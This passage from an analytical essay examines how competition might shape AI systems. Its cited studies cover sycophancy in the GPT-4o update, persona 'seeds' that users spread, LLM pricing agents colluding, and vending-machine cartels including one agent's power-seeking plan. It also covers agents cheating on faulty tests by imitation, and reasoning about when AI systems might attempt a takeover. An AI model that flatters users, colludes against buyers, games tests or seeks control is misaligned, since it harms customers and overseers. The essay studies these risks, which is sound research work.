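The largest figure in the abstract, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, comes from Qwen's social media posts. The number with false claims rose from about 17 to 49, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. But Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose only from about 9 to 13, and Llama's false social media posts became less common. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different training methods.

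Dishonesty explains very little of the gain in sales. Llama's win rate rose by 5.9 percentage points, while the share of misleading pitches rose by 0.3 points. Even if every extra misleading pitch had turned a loss into a win, something else, perhaps a livelier style, must have produced the other 5.6 points. A vendor could therefore remove the false claims without losing many customers.

The results went in the same direction with a second simulated audience, described by details such as age and income. Text feedback produced larger average gains in all three tasks, but false claims in campaign statements rose by only about 5%, compared with more than a quarter for the first audience. Populist rhetoric, which El and Zou also count as harmful, rose more.

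El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%). This suggests the simulated customers were realistic enough for the purpose. But the participants only read descriptions, so they could not return a disappointing product or leave a bad review.

More intensive training can make false claims much more common. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had models act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. The models had to persuade a simulated juror using a fixed list of evidence, which made inventions easier to identify. Training rewarded them almost entirely for how much they changed the juror's belief. When the juror started at a 10% probability of convicting, invented claims rose from about one per case to more than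 six.

In these trials, inventing and misrepresenting evidence were among the tactics most strongly associated with changing the juror's mind, though logical argument helped too. The models also got worse at recognising their own inventions, so some of the false claims may not have been deliberate. Penalties reduced misleading and coercive tactics by more than half, but the smaller model then became only 27% more persuasive, compared with about 75% when Wei and colleagues rewarded persuasion alone. A vendor that used such penalties could lose customers to one that didn't.

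### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI prepared many versions of its GPT-4o model for an update in April 2025. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that test users preferred the answers of one version, called HH internally, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH prolonged conversations and praised people too much. OpenAI released it anyway, completing the release on 25 April.

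Users immediately complained about the flattery. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI later said that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably helped weaken the main signal that had limited flattery. It had no specific pre-release test for flattery.

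The correction was only partial. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the last couple of updates had been too flattering, and these included the March version the company had just restored. OpenAI didn't want to go back further because the March version was better at maths, science and coding than earlier ones. Some flattery remained partly because it came with abilities the company wanted.

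### Whether protests kept GPT-4o alive

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Many users had become attached to the old model and protested. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, the company reversed its decision within 24 hours and made GPT-4o available again to paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) confirms that it did so because some of these subscribers said they liked the model's warmth and wanted more time to adapt.

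The protests therefore kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February, and a second campaign failed to change the date. The #keep4o movement called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026). *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users tried to recreate the model themselves.

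OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. With hundreds of millions of daily users, that would be several hundred thousand people. The figure understates the model's popularity if it counts people on free accounts, who couldn't choose it. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it.

GPT-4o's style outlasted the model itself. OpenAI says that users' feedback directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users can now adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is. So users' attachment affected what the company passed on to later versions, although GPT-4o didn't have to do anything to cause this.

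### Personas that users spread

Some chatbot personas have spread without any company deciding to copy them. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, looked through hundreds of Reddit accounts, many belonging to people who believed they had "awakened" a chatbot. The personas shared many traits, including an obsession with spirals. They became common in April 2025, and the vast majority of cases began with GPT-4o.

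Users share two kinds of text that reproduce these personas. A "seed" is a short prompt meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and a "spore" is a description of one particular persona that lets it reappear in a new conversation or on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half worked. Personas spreading this way resemble an ecosystem more than most competition between AI products does, although people still choose to post the seeds.

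A persona may spread just because it makes people want to share it, as a catchy song does. Lopez thinks this is the most likely explanation for most cases, but finds that many look like the deliberate work of an agent. Lopez found few full transcripts, so the evidence can't settle the question. If a user asks for help in awakening other chatbots, a compliant model will write a seed without having any aim of its own.

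A persona that was trying to spread would probably change its tactics when they failed. If a user refused to post a seed on Reddit, it might suggest a website or an email to a friend. It would also do this with users who had shown no interest in awakening anything.

One commenter objected that Lopez had left out the users' beliefs. Someone who thinks a conscious being is in trouble will naturally try to help it, so the comparison with parasites may add little. Another commenter replied that claiming to be conscious helps a persona spread, whether or not the claim is true. Both can be right, since users' belief in the claim would be the reason it helps the persona spread.

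It matters whether the personas could keep spreading without GPT-4o. Suppose 2,000 people see each seed, one in a thousand tries it, and it works half the time, so each seed produces one new persona on average. If 60% of users with a new persona post a seed, each persona leads to 0.6 more. Each persona that arises without a seed then leads to 2.5 in total, including itself, but the spread dies out once no more arise that way. This would fit Lopez's observation that activity fell in August, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o and then restored it only for paying users.

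Lopez didn't use a random sample, so the essay can't show how common such personas are. *Persona Parasitology* discusses what the comparison with parasites would predict, but no one seems to have systematically counted cases or measured how fast the personas spread yet.

### When flattery loses users

People don't always prefer more flattery. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports user studies on everyday tasks in which the ordinary version of a chatbot scored higher for satisfaction and trust than two flattering versions and a deliberately objective one. Ordinary models already endorse people's actions more than other people do, so competition may favour moderate flattery over either extreme.

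Flattery can also make a system less useful. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes a user who found the flattery annoying and could no longer trust ChatGPT's evaluations. But only about 1.3% of the discussions in that study mentioned losing trust in this way, and some users valued the validation.

A commenter on Lopez's essay suggested that flattery appeals more to people who don't know that the chatbot flatters everyone. This may help explain why HH did well in small tests but badly after its release, when users could compare its answers.

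Companies can also correct the problem themselves. OpenAI promised to test for flattery before each release and to block releases over it even when user tests look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o, and outside experts judged it safer. OpenAI also had legal reasons to act, since it faced five wrongful death lawsuits by November 2025.

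But the safer model made it harder to compete. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025 because of intense competition, and wrote that the new version wasn't connecting with users. One goal in an accompanying memo was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Flattery on a plateau

A plateau would give companies in some markets more reason to make their assistants flattering. If no assistant were noticeably more capable than the others, manner would be one of the few things that could attract or keep customers, and Caoui's data suggest that people's tastes already differ mainly over style. But a company would no longer have to keep a flattering version of its assistant just because that version was also better at maths.

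The extra time a plateau gives testers and buyers would be especially useful here. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, which is too often to learn whether people are better off after a year of using any one version.

But buyers can learn only if they eventually see the results. A mistake in a tax return may bring a letter from the tax office, but someone who loses a friend after taking flattering advice may blame the friend rather than the advice. A plateau would therefore probably weaken the incentive to flatter in tools like the builder's drawing checker and strengthen it in companion apps.

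## Would the systems compete or collude?

AI systems that compete for the same customers or computing power can fight over them, share them or collude in ways that harm others. Which they do depends mainly on how much they would lose by fighting, whether they will deal with each other again and how well they can predict each other.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways in which groups of agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal get in each other's way. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to reach an outcome that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as when sellers keep prices high. A change that prevents conflict can therefore encourage collusion.

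### When fighting pays

The biologist John Maynard Smith used the hawk-dove game to explain why animals often settle disputes without serious injury. The game also applies to two freight agents that want the same loading slot at a warehouse. The slot is worth 2 to each. A "hawk" insists on having it, and a "dove" backs down if the other agent insists. Two doves share the slot and get 1 each. Two hawks fight, and each wins the slot half the time and loses 5 the other half, so each gets (2 − 5) ÷ 2 = −1.5 on average.

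If a share *h* of the agents are hawks, the average payoffs are:

hawk: −1.5*h* + 2(1 − *h*) = 2 − 3.5*h*

dove: 1 − *h*

These payoffs are equal when *h* is 0.4. Hawks do better below that share and doves do better above it, so the population settles at 40% hawks. A fight requires two hawks, so only 16% of encounters lead to one. The average payoff is 0.6, although every agent would get 1 if they were all doves.

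The share of hawks equals the value of the prize divided by the damage from losing a fight. If the damage doubles to 10, hawks fall to 20% and fights to 4% of encounters. If it drops below 2, the value of the prize, every agent becomes a hawk. But selection responds only to damage that affects copying. If a haulage company blames the warehouse for its delayed lorries and keeps its agent, fighting doesn't make that agent less likely to be copied.

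Repeated dealings can make sharing worthwhile. Suppose an agent shares until its partner insists on a slot, after which the agent insists at every meeting. A partner that insists gets 2 once and nothing afterwards, since backing down is better than fighting. Sharing would have given it 1 at every meeting, which adds up to more on average if the chance of another meeting is always above 50%. This strategy works only if agents recognise each other, which is why agents in large anonymous groups found it harder to cooperate in the experiments described earlier.

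A plateau would make the same agents more likely to meet again, because they would be replaced less often. If two agents meet monthly and each has a one in three chance of being replaced after every meeting, the chance that both will be there next month is 44%, which is too low to make sharing worthwhile. If each lasts three years on average, the chance is about 95%. New versions that inherited records of past dealings would have a similar effect even without a plateau.

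Behaving like doves harms nobody when two systems share a loading slot, but when two sellers do it by avoiding a price war, their customers pay higher prices.

### Pricing agents that avoid price wars

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two AI agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. The agents couldn't communicate. They were told to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. Their prices ended up above the competitive level, at which neither seller could gain by changing its own price alone. When told that lower prices sell more, the agents set lower prices, but still above the competitive level.

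The agents wrote plans for themselves between rounds, and in some they warned against starting a price war. When Fish and colleagues reran parts of the experiment with such a warning in place of the agent's own plan, the agent set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to respond to a price cut by charging lower prices for several rounds, which is a milder version of the punishment that sustains sharing in the hawk-dove game.

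Two later studies measured how much the result depends on the sellers. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 and told agents to consider profits over longer or shorter periods. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in each market, using cheap models from four companies.

| Study | Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
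|---|---|---|
| Keppo and colleagues | Two patient agents | 22% |
| Keppo and colleagues | One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Keppo and colleagues | Two, one with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| Keppo and colleagues | Three patient agents | 36% |
| Keppo and colleagues | Four patient agents | 11% |
| Keppo and colleagues | Five patient agents | 3% |
| Lee | Four Claude agents | 44% |
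| Lee | Four Gemini agents | 72% |
| Lee | Four DeepSeek agents | 13% |
| Lee | One agent from each of the four companies | 6% |

A perfect cartel in Lee's market would charge 54% more than the competitive price. The Gemini agents exceeded that because in four of their 20 runs they stuck at an opening price so high that each agent earned less than half the competitive profit. Agents using OpenAI's GPT-5 nano averaged 97% above the competitive price, but they never settled on a stable price and didn't profit from charging more. High prices alone therefore don't prove that sellers have learned to collude, though buyers overpay either way.

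Differences between sellers don't always protect buyers. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, a larger model and a smaller one kept prices 21% above the competitive level, almost as high as two identical agents did. This happened because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Lee found no significant difference overall between mixed and single-model markets. The market with all four companies' models was less collusive, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

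There is also evidence from real markets, though it involves simpler software. Hammond and colleagues report that after German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. According to Lee, margins rose only where both competitors had adopted the algorithms.

Selection could undermine this kind of collusion. In Lee's markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents, the Gemini agents held prices up, but the DeepSeek agents charged slightly less and earned more. If shops copied whichever agent earned the most, DeepSeek would replace Gemini. The average price was 1.82 in the mixed markets and 1.51 in markets with only DeepSeek agents.

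Improving the sellers' joint results can have the opposite effect. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, gave two competing GPT-5.2 agents the same instructions and had a model rewrite them to increase total profit. After three rewrites, prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to what a monopolist would earn from its product, although total profit hardly changed. The new instructions advised following rivals' price rises while keeping a steady discount, and they also worked in four markets that weren't used in the rewriting. A vendor that supplied pricing agents to every hotel in a town and tuned them to raise its customers' average profit would be doing much the same thing.

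### Cartels among vending machines

Agents that can exchange messages sometimes form explicit cartels. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench Arena, in which AI agents manage competing vending machines at the same location. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel in the simulation, and the price of bottled water rose to $3.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five runs with three newer models. Claude Fable 5 proposed every cartel, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted some proposals and GPT-5.5 never did. In separate simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, a difference that could be due to chance. Fable 5 also planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer that depended on it for supplies. That is power-seeking, but Fable 5 finished last in the Arena. Its reasoning showed that it knew the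 customers were simulated, so it might behave differently in a real business.

The cartels were fragile. Reece (2026) describes a later contest in which the agents bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When its rivals agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. If three sellers had been sharing the market equally and every customer then chose the cheapest, Sol would have given up one cent of profit per bottle to sell three times as many. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Sol won the contest, so breaking the most agreements wasn't the best strategy.

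Andon Labs had told these agents to make more money than the other models. A cartel that enriches all its members equally doesn't help any of them do that, except by giving them a chance to get ahead by breaking the agreement. Agents told only to earn as much as possible would have had more reason to keep their agreements.

### Habits that spread by imitation

Harmful behaviour can also spread among AI agents without any of them being copied or removed. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them using the same OpenAI model. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests contained an error that would make a correct solution fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass a test, and agents could report the error instead.

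When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% cheated if the record included a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% if it contained only honest work. Other OpenAI models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Rejecting the cheats only partly prevented more cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated anyway. The record may have encouraged cheating partly by making it seem permitted and partly by showing agents how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass. When the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the cheat, a warning from an honest teammate reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In another experiment, where the record showed that the system had accepted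 it, 82% still cheated after a warning.

Vaid also placed one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256. Every agent could see the latest work of six neighbours, and the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Cheating agents would have to leave about 51% more copies per round than honest agents to spread that fast through selection alone. With a 10% advantage, they would have reached only 14%. Imitation probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because some agents cheated after merely seeing honest solutions fail.

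The habit weakened when a new agent took over. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents that continued in the same conversation cheated on a second problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. Fresh agents given only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time. Imitation can therefore spread a habit quickly among the agents now running, but later versions may lose it unless vendors preserve it in a shared memory or in training data.

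### Would rival systems obstruct one another?

Some people hope that AI systems trying to take control would get in each other's way. Suppose their goals are incompatible. A system that waits can become more powerful, but meanwhile people build more rivals and release new versions that may replace it. If all the rivals are equally strong, its chance of ending up in control is roughly the chance that it could overpower people, divided by the number of rivals.

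Say there are ten such systems and each has a 2% chance of overpowering people. Dividing that by ten gives each system an overall chance of 0.2%. If the 2% doubles every year while the number of systems grows by half, the overall chance rises to about 0.5% after three years, so it makes sense for a system to wait. If the number of systems triples every year instead, the chance falls to 0.06%. Weak systems would then do best to act early, and their failed attempts would warn people. A system that came close to succeeding would also face all the others, some of which might win people's trust by exposing it.

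If AI progress levelled off, each system's abilities would hardly grow while new rivals kept arriving. Waiting would help a system only if its owners gave it more permissions or resources. By this argument, systems that seek influence, if any exist, would try to gain it early and clumsily.

Most purpose-built systems probably wouldn't have goals that are incompatible with everyone else's. An agent built to deliver freight has little reason to oppose one built to read X-rays. That makes serious conflict between them unlikely, but it also gives them less reason to expose each other's misconduct. Systems built on the same model may collude even more easily. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument that an agent facing a near-copy of itself should cooperate, because the copy will probably make the same choice.

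Systems with conflicting goals could also negotiate. If two equally strong systems expected a fight to destroy 30% of what they were fighting over, each would expect to get 35% by fighting and 50% by agreeing to an equal split. But each would have to trust the other to keep the agreement. Freight agents have a reason to keep theirs because they will deal with each other again over the next loading slot, whereas a system that had taken control might never need its partner again. Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI systems may have new ways to make binding commitments or inspect one another, though most of the research on this is still theoretical.

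Rivalry therefore seems a weak safeguard, especially if many of the rivals are the same few models with different instructions.

### How specialisation changes the outcome

Separate niches reduce conflict, but sellers can also create niches by colluding. Lee describes a 2024 study in which two AI-run firms could each sell two products. Without communicating, each withdrew from the product that its rival could make more cheaply, which left buyers of both products with less competition. *Institutional AI* (2026), which used the same kind of market, notes that the firms in the 2024 study had persistent memory.

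Specialisation makes systems from different niches more likely to miscoordinate when they have to work together. Hammond and colleagues tuned one driving model on American rules, which require drivers to pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which they describe as requiring drivers to pull over to the left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while untuned models failed in two.

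Systems that sell to the same buyers compete directly, but a buyer can influence how they compete. Keppo and colleagues' results suggest that inviting five sellers instead of two would remove most of the overcharge. Sellers also find it harder to collude if they can't see each other's past prices, so a buyer that keeps bids private may pay less. A buyer is in a much weaker position if it has only two possible suppliers and both expect to deal with it for years.

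Shared base models make both useful coordination and collusion easier. In Lee's experiments, every Gemini agent opened at a price of 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, so sellers using the same model started at the same price without communicating. But a reviewer isn't necessarily lenient towards agents that share its model. In Vaid's experiment, a reviewer rejected nearly all the cheats even though it used the same model as the agents whose work it checked.

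Open communication makes explicit cartels possible. In the LessWrong post *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, sellers that could message each other proposed minimum prices and took turns winning. Blocking messages wouldn't solve the problem, since Fish and colleagues' agents kept prices high without communicating. It would also stop honest agents from warning others. Such warnings worked well in Vaid's teams when they came before the system had accepted a cheat.

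If AI progress levelled off, quiet collusion among specialised systems seems a more likely problem than open conflict, because the same few sellers, built on the same few models, would interact in each niche for years.

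## Could people lose influence if no AI system sought it?

People could lose influence even if every AI system did only what its owner asked. Companies and governments might hand work over to AI because it is cheaper, and then need people less. Researchers disagree about how far this would go and whether people could undo it.

### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want. People partly secure this deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' dependence on people matters more, though it is less visible. Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages, so other companies make what workers want. In the United States, consumer spending is around 70% of GDP, and about 60% of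 GDP goes to pay for labour. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A state that wants skilled workers has to build schools, and if it treats its citizens too badly, its police may refuse to obey.

AI could make employers and governments less dependent on people, which would also weaken people's deliberate control over them. A strike achieves little if the employer can run more copies of an AI agent, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies has less to lose by neglecting everyone else. Where institutions already reward something harmful, AI would help them pursue it more effectively.

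Losses in one area can then spread to others. Companies that profit from automation can lobby for laws that favour it, much as tobacco companies spent decades influencing policy and public attitudes. Even if no AI system seeks influence, people could end up richer but making a smaller share of economic decisions or, in a worse outcome, struggling to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

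The nearest existing case is the rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue and needs little from its citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and states that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have spent heavily on their citizens while giving them little say in government. The comparison is therefore better evidence that people could lose political influence than that they could lose income. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that the order of events matters. This fits the paper's advice to introduce the tax before governments lose their reason to care about their citizens.

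### Goals that are easy to measure

Christiano's *What failure looks like* explains how institutions could drift even while they appeared to succeed. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as reducing reported crimes, but badly for preventing crime, because some crimes never appear in the figures. AI lets institutions try far more strategies, including ones that improve the figures by discouraging victims from reporting.

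People would notice some of these failures and choose better measures. Christiano expects this to work for a while. But as the systems grew more complex, people would need AI to find the faults too, and they would have to judge that AI by some other easy measure. People might never all agree that something had gone wrong, partly because many of them really would be getting richer.

### Competition that nobody directs

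*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that continue regardless of who carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it hardly matters who is in front.

In Critch's main story, companies adopt software that manages staff and makes business decisions, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies increasingly trade with each other. They sell people cheap goods for years, but eventually use up resources that people need to survive. In one version, these companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow. In another, the banks automate to keep up. Both versions end the same way, so replacing one company's AI system wouldn't prevent that outcome. Critch recommends reducing the competitive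 pressure as well as improving each system.

One commenter on the post objected that the story assumes much of the economy always makes the most efficient change, whereas large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may rebel. Keeping some resources for human purposes may also slow growth less than the story implies. Suppose one group of companies reinvests 99% of its profits, another reinvests 95%, and each group's growth rate is proportional to the share it reinvests. The second group loses ground, but very slowly. By the time the first has grown 10,000-fold, the second has grown about 6,900-fold.

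Critics also objected that an AI chief executive that served its owners well would warn them where the company was heading. The reply was that boards would tell it to consult them less often, because rivals that held fewer meetings moved faster. Each board would regret this but couldn't get the others to stop. The critics answered that a system that keeps its owners content while drifting away from what they want is a bad product, which companies have every reason to fix. Much of this disagreement depends on how far a company falls behind its rivals when its AI consults the board.

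In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. The term doesn't cover competition that people set up for a purpose, as when a government lets shops compete for customers.

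Assadi sees three ways to avoid such a future. A world government could ban practices that are profitable but unwanted. Strong coordination could do the same without one, as in the Turkish fishing community of Alanya, where licensed fishers drew lots for numbered spots and moved along by one each day. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its competitors, as hunter-gatherers on remote islands could before ships reached them. If competition is certain to prevail without any of these, then:

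P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Someone who gives each of the three safeguards a 50% chance of working, supposing the earlier ones fail, gets at least a 12.5% chance that people lose influence. To get below 1%, they would have to give each safeguard about a 79% chance. The weak point is the assumption that people would certainly lose influence if all three failed. Assadi himself observes that many countries restrict nuclear power although this probably makes them less competitive. Such restrictions might disappear over thousands of years, but they could easily outlast a plateau in AI progress.

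### Replies from owners, voters and regulators

Arbel and colleagues reply to Kulveit and colleagues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Someone will receive the gains from automation, and voters can demand a share for those who lose their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect this remedy to backfire, because a government that pays people's incomes gains power over them just as it stops needing their taxes. This worry is serious, but the outcome isn't certain, since pensioners in many countries depend on the state for much of their income and politicians still court their votes.

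Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and show societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss resistance and explain why they expect it to fail. But Jedlička is right that people often fight over new technology and that these fights change what happens next. He expects AI's path to branch, reverse or jump, which would make a smooth decline less likely but wouldn't ensure that the opposition wins.

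The most developed alternative comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did. Nearly 40 years passed between Edison's first power station and a clear effect on productivity, because factory owners had to rearrange whole buildings to benefit. They also expect people to keep valuable work, which would increasingly consist of specifying what AI systems should do and controlling them.

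Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the market to favour well-controlled AI, since "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". One tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in testing partly because its data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. The self-driving car company Cruise took more risks than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. Companies often compete by neglecting safety when customers can't judge it, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that regulators have repeatedly stopped this by making companies bear the cost.

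The two camps partly agree about human oversight. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could closely supervise AI work at the speed and scale at which it would happen. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if a person has to approve every AI decision, that person usually becomes a rubber stamp or the company loses to a less careful rival. They favour cheaper controls, such as audits, automatic stops, narrow permissions and actions that people can reverse.

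Slow adoption doesn't settle the argument. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual effects at first don't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies, and Kulveit and colleagues predict a gradual loss of influence. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor restate their case so that it depends less on speed. They argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, so individuals, companies and governments have many opportunities to intervene. It is unclear whether those opportunities would remain after years of delegation.

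### A bank over ten years

Suppose a bank receives 120,000 applications for personal loans a year, and its 50 loan officers spend 40 minutes on each. It brings in specialised AI systems to check documents, estimate risk, set interest rates and chase late payments. It also stops replacing officers who leave, about 15% of them each year. If nobody plans for anything else, this might be the result:

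| | At the start | After five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets goals? | The board, with officers using their judgement | The board, through targets for profit and missed payments | The board, relying on AI forecasts of what each target would do |
| Who inspects results? | Officers, on every application | Officers, when a system flags a problem | Another AI system, whose summaries a few managers read |
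| How much lending could people take back at once? | All of it | 44%, with 22 officers | 20%, with 10 officers |

The board keeps its legal power over goals throughout. If it wants to lend more to self-employed people, it can tell its vendors to change the systems. In practice, it faces the difficulty Christiano describes. Missed payments in the first year are easy to measure, and a system that tries thousands of loan terms may find that smaller early instalments reduce them, even if more borrowers default in year four. The bank also doesn't learn whether the people it rejected would have repaid. It could find out by lending to a few hundred of them at random and accepting some losses.

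The effect of competition is clearer with inspection. Paying 50 officers $80,000 each to review every application costs the bank $4 million a year. If it makes 60,000 three-year loans of $15,000 a year, that adds about 0.3 percentage points to the interest rate it has to charge, which is enough to lose customers to a rival that has automated its reviews.

But a single officer can check a random 2% of applications. If the systems get 5% of decisions wrong, that sample would give an estimated error rate of roughly 4% to 6%. Another five officers could maintain their skills by deciding a tenth of applications without AI. All six would add less than 0.04 points to the interest rate. Competition makes full review very hard to keep, as both camps expect, but it creates little pressure to cut audits or a small reserve of skilled people. On this point the example supports Narayanan and Kapoor.

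The bank could still neglect these controls or choose ones that don't work. It might use AI for the audits to save the last officer's salary. If the lending and auditing systems ran on the same general model, they could share its faults, and Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that their agreement on a wrong answer would look like successful cross-checking. Human audits can also fail, because organisations may correctly identify a fault and still not act for fear of liability, as a comment on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out. A manager who reports that the bank has wrongly rejected thousands of people may expose it to thousands of claims.

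The remaining officers might also give up their judgement without losing their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with fully autonomous agents. If these teams cost less but their work reflects human values less well, that work could become more common even though a person signs every decision.

After ten years, the bank could still reverse the change, but slowly. It could train new officers, though it would struggle to hire experienced ones if every other bank had made the same change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it, so dependence or temporary delegation isn't enough. The bank's case doesn't meet that standard, because its owners can replace the board, its regulator can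 order changes, and its depositors can leave. Jedlička recalls the sociologists' classic example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will. A lending scandal could frighten depositors in the same way, and might force a change faster than any audit.

Critch's argument implies that a single bank that returned to human lending would probably lose business, so a lasting change would have to come from a regulator with power over all the banks. In Critch's story, countries with strict rules fall behind those with loose ones, but this threat is weaker for personal loans because a government can set rules for anyone who lends to its residents. The regulator would still need staff who understood lending, and politicians would need a reason to support them. If regulators had automated too, and governments no longer depended on voters' work, the checks on the bank could fail together.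 The larger claim by Kulveit and colleagues depends on that combination, which is much harder to establish than the decline in one bank's staff.

### How far a plateau helps

A plateau would give the bank, like other buyers, more time to judge its lending system. That time would be valuable because a five-year loan takes five years to show its full result. Auditors could then compare the system's early decisions with what borrowers did.

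AI systems would also still depend on people for whatever they couldn't do. If AI took over a third of paid work by value, total output stayed the same and nobody found other work, labour's share of American GDP would fall from 60% to 40%. That would be a severe shock, but unlike a rentier state, the government would still have many wage earners to tax. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from economists, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse shortly before it is complete. A plateau that stopped automation early enough might therefore prevent the collapse.

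Kulveit and colleagues worry that people will stop learning skills, and companies will stop teaching them, because both expect AI to take over the work soon. If AI levelled off, it would become clearer which skills were still worth learning.

A plateau wouldn't remove the incentive to delegate tasks that AI already does well. The bank's systems can cut its costs whether or not a better model appears. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow change doesn't depend on a plateau either.

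Assadi points out that a slowdown would also give competition more time to act on institutions, as it would on AI products. But competition alone would act slowly when the savings are small. If dropping its last six officers let a bank grow 0.5% faster each year, banks that did so would need about 440 years to go from half the market to 90%. If managers copied a rival's cost cuts, the same shift could take two or three years.

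## Which rules would change what the competition rewards?

Rules can limit which AI systems get copied, control what passes to later versions, or change what makes a system succeed. Rana and Singh call these controlling replication, controlling heredity and reshaping selection. A limit on copying can work even if nobody knows which traits are dangerous, but a rule that rewards good behaviour needs somebody to be able to measure that behaviour.

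### Limits on copying

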